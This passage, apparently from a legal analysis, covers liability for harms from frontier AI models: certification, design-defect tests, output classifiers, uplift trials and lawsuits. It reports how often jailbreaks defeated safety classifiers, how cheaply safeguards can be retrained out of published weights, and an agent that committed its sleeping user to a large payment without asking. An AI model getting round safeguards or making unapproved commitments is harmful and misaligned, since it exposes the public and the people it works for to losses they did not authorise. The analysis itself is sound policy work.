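Ball's proposal avoids some of these problems. Government would authorize and oversee several private bodies, which could compete with different standards, and developers would choose whether to join one. Members would have to meet a heightened standard of care. They would be protected only from tort claims over customers' misuse, not from claims over harm a model does on its own. Competition could help the bodies find better methods, but it could also lead them to attract members by being lenient. Ball includes measures against this.

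He also prefers to regulate companies rather than individual models, partly because developers change their models almost every week. This is a strong objection to the original SB 813, which tied immunity to the certification of a model or application. Suppose a verifier certifies a model in January after testing its biology filter. In March, a researcher publishes a simple way around the filter. The developer waits for its next yearly review, and in June someone uses that method to make a toxin that kills 60 people.

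If certification gives immunity, the victims' families may recover nothing unless the certifier has already withdrawn its approval. Under a presumption like Colorado's, they could use the March publication to show that the developer had stopped being careful. Under the common-law default, the certificate would be good evidence about the filter in January but poor evidence about the decision to leave it unchanged in the spring. Ohio's law gives businesses about a year to adapt when a recognized framework changes, which is reasonable for revised password rules but far too long for fixing a known way to get a model's help with a toxin.

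Companies can comply with formal requirements while serious safety problems persist, as happened in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Kierans and colleagues cite research which found that nuclear governance there encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. A developer with full immunity would also be tempted to overlook problems, because finding a new weakness could cost it money without improving its legal position.

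For harms on this scale, a presumption of reasonable care is better than immunity. A developer that meets a demanding standard should receive that presumption, but lose it once it learns, or should have learned, that the certified safeguard no longer works. The developer would still have to keep testing after certification, and the results could affect its legal defense.

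## Reasonable alternative safeguards for a general-purpose model

Someone injured with a frontier model's help could sue over the developer's conduct and also over the model itself, under product liability law, which makes sellers pay for injuries from defective products. The plaintiff would probably allege a design defect, meaning a danger the maker built into every unit it sold. The court would compare the model with a safer version the developer could have sold instead, usually the same model with one more safeguard.

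### The test in section 2(b)

Suppose a dog knocks over an electric heater and the heater sets fire to a house. A $3 switch that cuts the power when the heater tips would have prevented the fire. Under section 2(b) of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* on products liability, published in 1998, a product is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced its foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product "not reasonably safe". The heater probably fails this test, even if its maker had good engineers.

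Courts decide whether an alternative design was reasonable by comparing its risks and utility with those of the product's actual design. They consider how likely and how serious the harm was, what warnings came with the product, what buyers expected, and how the change would have affected the product's price and usefulness. This risk-utility balancing resembles Learned Hand's negligence formula, but applies to a design.

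The official comments to section 2(b) do not require plaintiffs to build a prototype of the alternative design. An expert can instead testify that the maker could have adopted it in practice at the time of sale. But an alternative does not count if it would have introduced other dangers at least as great. A developer could use this rule to argue against a filter so broad that it would have stopped poison-control nurses from looking up antidotes.

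Many courts call liability under section 2(b) strict, but a maker is liable only if it could have sold a safer product. If a model with the best safeguards anyone could have built still helps a terrorist, its design is not defective, and the victims bear the loss that Weil wanted developers to pay for.

### California and New York

California courts use their own tests, from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when it began to tip. He jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had stabilizing arms and a roll bar. The California Supreme Court held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the risks of the design outweigh its benefits. Under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiff only has to show that the design caused the injury. The maker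 must then prove that the benefits outweigh the risks, because it has most of the technical evidence.

The same court limited the consumer-expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). In a collision, a Camaro's front wheel broke loose and crushed the floor against the driver's feet, breaking her ankles. Ordinary drivers know that a car should not explode while idling at a stoplight, but they do not know how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular crash. When a case depends on such technical questions, the jury must use the risk-benefit test.

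New York's highest court listed seven factors in *Voss v. Black & Decker* (1983), a case about the blade guard on a circular saw:

- the product's usefulness to the public and to the individual user
- how likely it is to cause injury
- whether a safer design was available
- whether a safer version would still work and sell at a reasonable price
- whether the plaintiff could have avoided the injury by using the product carefully
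- how aware the plaintiff was of the danger
- whether the maker could spread the cost of the improvement

| | Section 2(b) | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the maker leave out a reasonable alternative design? | Do the design's benefits outweigh its risks? | Would a reasonable person who knew the danger think the product's usefulness outweighed it? |
| Who has to prove it | The plaintiff | The maker, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury | The plaintiff |
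| Can consumer expectations decide the case? | No, but they are a factor | Yes, if everyday experience is enough to judge the design | No |

The burden of proof could decide a case about a missing safeguard. The developer knows how many harmless questions a stronger filter would have blocked and how much it would have slowed the model. In New York, the plaintiff would have to get the developer's records of this and use them to persuade a jury. In California, the developer would have to justify leaving out the filter, and would lose if it could not.

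*Voss* also requires plaintiffs to show a "substantial likelihood of harm", which may be difficult if the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. They could answer that courts should judge the likelihood together with the size of the harm, as the Fifth Circuit did with pool slides. Two of the seven factors, however, favor the victims of a mass-casualty attack, who could not have avoided the injury by careful use and may never have heard of the model. Courts in both states let bystanders sue over defective products.

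### What a plaintiff could propose

The RAISE Act, as passed by New York's legislature, included the words "alternative design" in its rule on harm inflicted by someone other than the developer. A lawyer bringing a product claim, or an attorney general arguing under that text that safeguards were not "appropriate", would have had to name a specific measure. The table lists five possible measures and the evidence each would need.

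| Alternative | Evidence that it existed at release | Evidence that it would have worked | Main cost to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output classifier | A rival or the developer itself used one, or an expert could have built one | It would probably have blocked the answers this attacker used | Harmless questions blocked, extra computation |
| Identity checks for sensitive uses | Other companies already checked customers | The attacker would have failed the check or given up | Privacy, delay, users without documents |
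| Staged access | The developer had selected testers it could have started with | Early users would have found the weakness in time | Benefits lost while others wait |
| Withholding the weights | The developer could have run the model on its own servers | The attacker needed a copy without safeguards | Research, private use and adaptation lost |
| Removing hazardous training data | Workable methods existed before training began | The model would have lacked the knowledge the attacker needed | Weaker answers for legitimate scientists |

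For most of these measures, the easiest element to prove would be that the measure existed. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages over nine months in 2019, and in April 2025 it began asking some business customers for identity documents before they could use its most advanced models. It is much harder to show that a measure would have stopped a particular attacker.

### Measurements of output classifiers

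*Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reports detailed tests of output classifiers, which use AI to filter a model's answers. The researchers sent 10,000 machine-written attempts to obtain forbidden information, mostly about chemical weapons, to a version of Claude, the company's main model. With refusal training alone, 86 percent of the attempts succeeded. Adding classifiers that checked both the questions and the answers reduced this to 4.4 percent. The guarded model refused 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic, a difference that was not statistically significant, and needed 23.7 percent more computation to run.

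A year later, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a more efficient design. A lightweight classifier checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a more compute-intensive classifier. This design refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and added about 1 percent to the computation.

Such improvements can change what counts as reasonable. Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, and each wrongly blocked request costs a user $1 in lost time. The older filter, which wrongly blocks an extra 0.38 percent of requests, would cost users about $139 million a year, while the newer one, at 0.05 percent, would cost them about $18 million. Leaving out the older filter might therefore have been reasonable in early 2025, while leaving out the newer one in 2026 might not be.

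These figures come from a company testing its own safeguards, and machine-written attempts differ from those of a determined person. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to try to defeat a demonstration version, and four of the 339 participants got past all eight levels. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that it had got around the safeguards of every system it tested. It also reported a large improvement. Its experts needed about ten minutes to defeat the biological safeguards of one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

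The plaintiff could use that report to argue that seven hours of expert work is beyond most attackers, so the stronger safeguard would probably have prevented the harm. The developer could answer that the safeguard still failed, and that someone planning mass murder might well spend seven hours breaking it.

The 4.4 percent figure is also less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, an attacker who made sixteen would more likely than not succeed at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker may learn from a failure, and a failure may indicate that the filter blocks the whole approach. Even so, a plaintiff would do better to propose a filter together with monitoring that suspends an account after several blocked requests, which would limit the attacker to a few attempts.

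### Removing knowledge before training

A model that never learned how to make a pathogen more dangerous can reveal less if its filter fails. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, August 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights on text stripped of material on hazardous biology. These models did about as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on unfiltered text. They also resisted learning the missing material during up to 10,000 rounds of further training, totaling 300 million tokens (fragments of text). Filtering the data used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

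The method is limited because the models could still use hazardous information that someone gave them. Frontier models are also much larger than these models, and a model that reasons well may work out some of what its developer removed. A developer would argue that success with a small model does not prove the design was practical for its own model. That argument would be strongest for a model trained before August 2025 and would weaken as others used the method on larger models.

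Data removal must also happen before training, whereas a developer can add an output classifier to a finished model in weeks. A plaintiff who proposes data removal is therefore arguing that the developer should have trained a different model. Repeating a $200 million training run would cost far more than filtering the data at the start. If the developer could have foreseen the danger before training, it is fair to assess the alternative as of that time, when the developer could still have filtered the data at little cost.

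### One model and millions of uses

Someone who buys a saw with a better blade guard gets both the inconvenience and the protection. A frontier model's safeguard often inconveniences one person and protects another. For example, a microbiologist might lose an afternoon because the model refuses a question, while the safeguard protects a stranger from disease.

An average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for some users. In the example above, a rate of 0.05 percent means that 50,000 of 100 million daily requests are blocked. If one million of the daily requests concern biology and include all the blocked ones, the filter blocks 5 percent of biology questions. A court should ask for the refusal rate among the users most likely to encounter the filter. It should also consider who would benefit from a narrower version. Identity checks might let the microbiologist through and leave the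 filter in place for anonymous users, which is probably better than a single setting for everyone.

A developer may object that a heavily restricted model is a different product. New York's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Adamo v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (2008). A smoker with lung cancer argued that the companies should have sold only cigarettes with less tar and nicotine. The court ruled against her because a cigarette's only function is to satisfy smokers, and she had not shown that smokers would have found those cigarettes acceptable. Chemists would have the same objection to a model that refuses all chemistry questions, but a model that refuses 0.05 percent of requests still does what nearly all its users want.

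Some business customers ask for a version of a model with fewer safeguards. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a school bus backed into a driver after the bus company had declined to buy an optional reversing alarm. New York's highest court held that a manufacturer is not liable for leaving out optional safety equipment if the buyer knows the product and the option well, the product is reasonably safe without it in some normal uses, and the buyer is in a position to weigh the risks in its own use. A pharmaceutical company with secure laboratories might meet those conditions, but an anonymous customer who wants the biology filter off does not, because the developer cannot tell how that customer will use the model.

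### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights has fewer alternative safeguards available, because output classifiers, monitoring and identity checks do not protect downloaded copies. The remaining alternatives are removing hazardous training data, giving selected researchers access before release, and withholding the weights.

The date of the comparison also depends on how the company releases the model. Section 2(b) concerns what was practical when the maker sold or distributed the product. A company that runs a model on its own servers supplies it again every day, so a plaintiff could argue that the design had to be reasonable on the day the attacker used it. If someone had published a better filter two months earlier, the company should perhaps have installed it by then. For published weights, the relevant date is probably the day of publication, which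 protects the developer from blame for lacking safeguards that others invented later. But the developer knew on that day that it could never add later safeguards to the copies it released, and a court could count this as one of the design's foreseeable risks.

The Restatement generally imposes no duty to recall a product unless a statute or government order requires a recall. The case would therefore depend on whether withholding the weights was a reasonable alternative. The developer would argue that a hosted model is a different product for people who need to run the model offline or study its internals. Courts are reluctant to hold that an entire kind of product is defective, so this defense might succeed for a model of modest ability. It would be weaker if tests had shown that the model could help a novice make a pathogen, and weaker still if the developer could have given researchers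 access under contract.

The Restatement defines a product as something "distributed commercially", so it may not cover every free model. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid services probably distributes them commercially, but a university laboratory might not.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Product liability generally does not cover services, so a court has to decide whether a model is a product before it can compare designs. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida partly answered this question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app in which people chat with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the app was a service and that the First Amendment protected its output.

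The judge let the product claims continue "so far as" they arose from defects in the app and not from "ideas or expressions" within it. Garcia complained that the app did not confirm users' ages, imitated human mannerisms, and gave users no way to report problems or exclude indecent content. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations had been possible only because of these alleged defects. She relied partly on a Florida ruling that Lyft's app was a product. The plaintiff in that case had been hit by a Lyft driver whom the app had allegedly distracted.

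The judge treated the chatbot as a product, but only for claims about the app's design, and she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. Later accounts simplify this ruling. The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned its design features, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* treats whether it is a product as an open question. The parties settled before any court ruled on whether the design was defective.

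Identity checks and staged access count as design under the Florida judge's distinction because they resemble the missing age check. An output classifier is harder to place because it works by judging words. The developer would argue that a plaintiff who wants a better filter is complaining about information rather than design. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court held that the contents of a mushroom guide were not a product, although two readers who relied on it needed liver transplants. The court distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A model that diagnoses why someone's experiment keeps failing is more like a tool than a book is. The judge also counted the inability to exclude indecent content as a design complaint, which helps a plaintiff who proposes a filter.

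She left the free-speech question open, writing that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech at that stage, so the company can raise the point again. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a critical commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early wins like this one may give plaintiffs "false hope".

### The suits against OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. Their amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* includes strict liability and negligence claims for defective design and failure to warn. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT fails California's consumer-expectations test because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also proposed an alternative design. Bloomberg Law's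 *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm.

That allegation is evidence that a safeguard existed, because OpenAI could hardly call its own technology impractical. It doesn't show that the safeguard would have worked, since a filter that recognizes song lyrics may be much worse at recognizing a person in danger. OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had long-standing risk factors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

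In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy signed an order coordinating the Raine case with similar suits (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) puts the initial number at twelve. By 1 December, 33 cases were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, and that dispute was still open. If Schulman agreed with OpenAI, the strict liability claims would probably fail, but the plaintiffs could still argue negligence.

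In another San Francisco suit, a woman suing as Jane Doe claims that OpenAI's automated system flagged her former boyfriend for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025 and deactivated his account. An employee reviewed the account and restored it the next day, according to the complaint in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026). These claims are unproven. If they are true, the alternative safeguard was already in use, and keeping it in effect would have meant denying one user access.

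Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account in that case locked until a hearing in May 2026. OpenAI had already suspended the account, and locking one account is far simpler than redesigning a model. Still, the order shows that a court can limit access within days when it knows which user is dangerous.

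The closest thing to a tested theory comes from social media litigation. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed a young user. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that the trial judge upheld the verdict on 9 June, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff regardless of its content. Meta expects to win on appeal. Because the jury found negligence, its verdict does not establish that an app is a product. SCOCAblog argues that California should extend product liability to platform features, which means the law has not clearly done so yet.

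One California trial judge's ruling on whether software is a product would not bind other judges. In *Argast v. Uber* (2023), Judge Marcella McLaughlin let a claim that Uber's app was a product go forward, but noted that written trial court rulings have no value as precedent in the state. Developers will not have a reliable answer in California until an appeals court rules.

### From individual injuries to catastrophic harm

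Most of these suits concern people who harmed themselves after long conversations with a chatbot. In a mass-casualty case, the user would more likely have deceived the model to harm strangers. Judge Richard Seeborg recognized a similar difference in a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes his view that whether the model encouraged harm to others is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged self-harm. The distinction also applies to safeguards, because a feature that ends a distressing conversation and suggests a helpline would not stop a chemist who shows no distress while seeking help with a weapon.

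Three suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University are closer to the subject of the state AI laws. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The victims' families and survivors amended their claims, and in November OpenAI again asked the court to dismiss them (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). If the court ruled on the argument that ChatGPT is not a product, developers would learn whether a missing filter can count as a design defect when the harm comes from what the model told a criminal.

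Product liability also covers fewer losses than the state laws do. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed claims about an addictive gambling app in *De Leon v. DraftKings* because state law required physical injury, according to Mondaq's article on product claims. Courts also generally refuse to award damages for purely financial losses under product liability. If a model acting alone stole $1 billion from bank accounts without injuring anyone or damaging physical property, the loss could count as critical harm under the RAISE Act as passed, but a product liability claim would probably fail.

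The design comparison may be easier in one respect when a model acts without instructions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, whose user asked it to arrange a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. A plaintiff could propose the obvious alternative of requiring the agent to ask before it commits the user to a large payment. This would take a few seconds of the user's time and block no legitimate request. Yao also notes that California's AB 316 prevents developers from defending themselves simply by saying that the AI acted autonomously. A developer could still argue that no reasonable design would have prevented the act. An agent capable of catastrophic harm might also be able to get around a requirement to ask first.

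## Misuse by others and the model's contribution to harm

Most of the disasters that legislators had in mind would require a person to commit a crime. A model can explain how to make a nerve agent, but a person has to buy the chemicals, mix them and release the result. If sued, the developer will blame that person. The attorney general or victim bringing the suit then has to show that the model contributed enough to the crime to make its developer legally responsible. California's SB 1047 and the two versions of New York's RAISE Act set different standards for how much contribution is enough.

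### Liability for another person's crime

Courts begin with factual cause, usually by asking whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care. In a negligence suit over a missing output filter, they compare the model as released with the same model plus the filter. The claim fails if the attacker would have bypassed the filter or gotten the same help from a rival's model.

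The but-for test produces a strange result when either of two causes would have been enough to cause the harm. If two careless campers start separate fires that merge and destroy a cabin, each can say that the other's fire would have destroyed it anyway. Courts avoid excusing both by asking whether each camper's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the loss. California's standard jury instruction defines this as a factor that is more than remote or trivial but need not be the only cause. In most cases, the judge adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

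The harm must also be of a foreseeable kind, and harm from someone else's deliberate crime often does not qualify. Lawyers call such a crime a superseding cause. But a crime does not excuse a defendant who had a duty to guard against it.

New York's highest court applied this exception in *Kush v. City of Buffalo* (1983). Two teenagers with summer jobs at a public high school took chemicals from an unsecured laboratory and left them in bushes outside. An eight-year-old boy found the chemicals and was burned when they ignited. The court held that the theft did not excuse the school's failure, because the risk of theft by students was what made it careless to leave the chemicals unsecured. If a developer has a duty to keep its model from helping people make weapons, the developer cannot escape liability just because someone used the model to make one.

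It is less certain whether a developer owes that duty to strangers. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), the same court held that handgun makers owed no duty of care in their marketing to people shot with illegally obtained guns. The makers were connected to the killers only through a chain of distributors and dealers. A company that runs a model on its own servers is in a different position, since it answers the attacker's questions itself and can close the account. A developer that publishes its model's weights looks more like the gun makers, because it may never deal with the attacker.

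### What each text counts as a contribution

| | SB 1047 | RAISE Act as passed | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required link to the harm | The model "caused or materially enabled" it | The developer's use, storage or release of the model "caused or materially enabled" it | The developer's activity will "materially contribute" to it |
| Added conditions when a person misuses the model to make a weapon | None | The developer's activities were a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable as a probable consequence, and reasonable measures could have prevented or mitigated it | The model provides "expert-level assistance" |
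| Public information | Outside the definition if an ordinary person could reasonably get it elsewhere | No exclusion | Outside the definition if public in a "substantially similar form" |

None of the texts defines "materially", which lawyers usually take to mean more than trivially. The verbs differ more, since "enable" suggests making something possible, while a person can "contribute" to something that was already possible.

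The conditions in the middle column come from a sentence in the New York State Senate's print B about harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". They resemble the common-law tests, but a developer could have argued that the word "probable" excluded nearly every weapons disaster, because an attack with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 is not probable in the everyday sense.

A court would have had good reasons to reject that argument. Chemical and biological attacks almost always involve a human attacker, so the argument would have left the weapons part of the definition with almost nothing to cover. Judges have also long used "probable consequence" for results that follow naturally from an act, without requiring odds above 50 percent. Finally, only the attacker's conduct had to be foreseeable, not his success, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can expect a few of them to ask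 for help with weapons.

The condition about prevention was a more serious problem because it could have weakened the deployment bar where the public needed it most. Suppose a model gives useful weapons advice that no known filter or security measure can block. The developer could have argued that nobody could reasonably have prevented the misuse, so the resulting deaths would not count as critical harm and the bar would not apply. The attorney general would have replied that the "safety protocols" mentioned in the same sentence include a decision to delay or cancel the release. That is the better reading because legislators required developers to test for unreasonable risk, and the tests would have had little purpose if a bad result could never stop a release.

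The amended act has no such conditions for misuse by others, although it still lets a developer argue that someone else was responsible.

New York's exclusion for public information is mostly narrower than California's. Under California's SB 1047, a developer could have pointed to smaller models as an alternative source, so the exclusion would have covered more as those models improved. The New York State Senate (2026) ruled out general-purpose models of any size as a source. New York's exclusion is wider in one respect, because it does not require the information to be accessible to an ordinary person. It could therefore cover a paper that only specialists would know how to find.

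### A novice with a published paper

Suppose a man with no scientific training finds a published paper about a toxin and cannot follow it. A model explains the paper in plain language. When his first attempts fail, he describes them and the model works out what went wrong.

Under SB 1047, the developer would argue that the paper was public, and the attorney general would reply that information is not accessible to an ordinary person who cannot understand it. The developer has the better argument about the explanation, at least if textbooks or videos explain the same material, because "accessible" more naturally describes what people can find than what they can understand. The exclusion would not protect the advice about his failed attempts, because nobody had published that advice.

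The RAISE Act as passed had no exclusion, so the dispute would have been about whether the model was a substantial factor in the harm. If the user's chat history showed that he had failed for weeks and then succeeded soon after the model advised him, the attorney general would have had strong evidence.

Under the amended act, a plain explanation might not be "substantially similar" in form to a technical paper, so the exclusion protects the developer less. But the model's help must also amount to expert-level assistance. If that means the kind of help an expert could give, diagnosing the failed attempts probably qualifies, but paraphrasing the paper may not, since a good undergraduate could do it.

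### A chemist who saves a month

A trained chemist could make a nerve agent alone in seven months, or in six with a model's help. SB 1047 fits this case poorly because it is hard to say that the model enabled an attack the chemist could already carry out.

Under the RAISE Act as passed, the developer would also have argued that the attack would have happened anyway. The attorney general could have answered that the extra month mattered, but would have needed evidence, for example that the police were already investigating the chemist and would probably have arrested him in that month.

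The amended act covers the chemist most easily, because saving an expert a month of work is a contribution and probably takes expert-level help. A large developer's framework would therefore have to address this danger, and the act would bar the developer from making misleading statements about it. If the attack killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, the developer would have to report it to the state within 72 hours of learning of it. None of these duties would require the developer to strengthen its safeguards.

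### A copy without its safeguards

A company publishes a model's weights. Someone outside the company spends a few dollars retraining a copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests, then posts the copy online. Another person uses it to make a pathogen.

Because of a drafting slip, the definition of a derivative in California's SB 1047, read literally, left out a copy whose safeguards someone had retrained away for $3 but covered a copy whose safeguards someone had removed in another way. A court would probably have avoided this odd result by finding that the original model had materially enabled the harm, since the bill covered harm from a developer's "release" of a model. Someone who retrained a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties.

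The RAISE Act as passed defined deployment to include making a model available for modification and required developers to test whether modifications could increase the risk. The developer could hardly have called the stranger's conduct unforeseeable, because Brookings had reported in 2024 how cheaply people could make such modifications. The parties would have argued mostly about prevention, particularly whether the developer should have removed hazardous training data or kept the weights private.

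Under the amended act, a retrained copy is still a frontier model, because the computing power used in the original training run counts toward the threshold. Deployment still includes making a model available for modification. The developer's framework must therefore address the danger of modified copies, but the act does not forbid releasing the model.

### Measuring what a model adds

In all three cases, someone has to estimate what the attacker could have done without the model. Researchers call the difference the model makes "uplift". The most direct way to measure it is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the model, so other differences between the groups tend to balance out.

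*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind, which ran from June to August 2025. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants had to work out for themselves how to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless laboratory virus, which are the core steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence.

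Four people in the model group (5.2 percent) completed all three steps, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting novices' success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so a developer could not fairly cite it as proof that models do not help.

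Other results point to modest help. The model group succeeded at growing cells more often than the internet group (68.8 percent versus 55.3 percent) and about six days sooner. A larger share of the model group also reached each of 21 smaller steps, out of 22 that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis afterwards because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

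Models of the same generation helped novices much more with computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for such biology problems and found substantial uplift. One explanation for the difference is that laboratory work depends on manual skill, which people learn better by watching than by reading. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

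Poor advice from the models was also partly to blame. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as requesting the right DNA fragments. But many had requested wrong ones too, and only 29 went on to use both the right fragments and the right method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41 percent. Some of the others might have failed at the bench even with good advice, so 41 percent is the most that good advice could be expected to achieve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they predict that new trials could find more uplift.

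The right comparison group also depends on the legal standard. Hong and colleagues compared models with an internet from which they had removed AI, which closely matches the amended RAISE Act's exclusion. Under SB 1047, the internet group should arguably have had smaller models too. A negligence suit over a missing filter requires a different comparison, in which both groups have the model but only one has the filter.

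### Developers' assessments of newer models

Developers' own conclusions about their 2026 models sound more worrying than the trial. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but not "CB-2" capabilities, which concern new ones. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, explains that CB-1 means significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol at its "High" level for biological and chemical capabilities, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The company's April 2025 framework defined that level as meaningful help for novices beyond what 2021 tools could give them.

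These findings don't contradict the trial, because the models are about a year newer and a company may treat a model as dangerous when it cannot rule the danger out. Developers also rely on different kinds of tests, and none of those described here had novices do physical laboratory work. In an earlier Anthropic trial, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's later tests, reports that their participants were biologists with doctoral-level training but no weapons expertise. None produced a plan that graders judged both greatly improved by the model and credible to carry out. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 included simulated laboratory work, according to Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*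 (2026).

There is less evidence about skilled attackers. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, it judged the uplift to be limited for people who could not otherwise develop weapons, but was uncertain how much the model might speed up people who already had the expertise. Neither the trial nor the company's conclusions would do much to help an attorney general prove that the chemist saved a month.

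A test also has to match the version of the model that people can use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company released one model in two forms in September 2026, and the general version, Claude Fable 5.1, has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Tests of the model without safeguards show how much harm the safeguards have to prevent. To estimate the remaining risk, a court would need tests of the version on sale, including attempts to defeat its safeguards.

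### From a ratio to a court's decision

After an attack, a plaintiff has to prove that it more likely than not would not have succeeded without the model. Suppose 100 novices would succeed without a model and 142 with one, a ratio of 1.42. The model accounts for 42 of the 142 successes, or about 30 percent, so the ratio alone does not prove that the model caused any particular success. If the ratio is R, the model's share of the successes is (R − 1) / R, which exceeds one-half only when R is greater than 2. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a federal appeals court applying California law required families who blamed a morning-sickness drug for birth defects to provide statistical evidence that the drug more than doubled the risk.

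The same ratios mean something different before any attack, when the question is how much risk a release adds. The table assumes that novices without models have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills 10,000 people. That figure is invented, but the lowest and highest ratios come from the laboratory trial, where they are the estimate and upper limit for a typical task.

| Ratio of success with a model to success without | Share of successes due to the model | Expected deaths added per year |
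|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | 30 percent | 0.42 |
| 2 | 50 percent | 1 |
| 2.62 | 62 percent | 1.62 |

A ratio of 1.42 would not prove causation in a victim's lawsuit, but it could still justify an inexpensive safeguard. The plaintiff could also offer evidence about the particular attacker, such as a conversation in which the model corrected the mistake that had stopped him.

The trial cannot be used to estimate the other figures in this calculation, which are how many people would attempt an attack and how many would get caught, because its participants were paid to attend and did not have to obtain materials in secret. If models also doubled the number of people who tried, a 1.42-fold increase in their success rate would become a 2.84-fold increase in successful attacks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case, and a judge should be wary of a developer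 that uses them that way.

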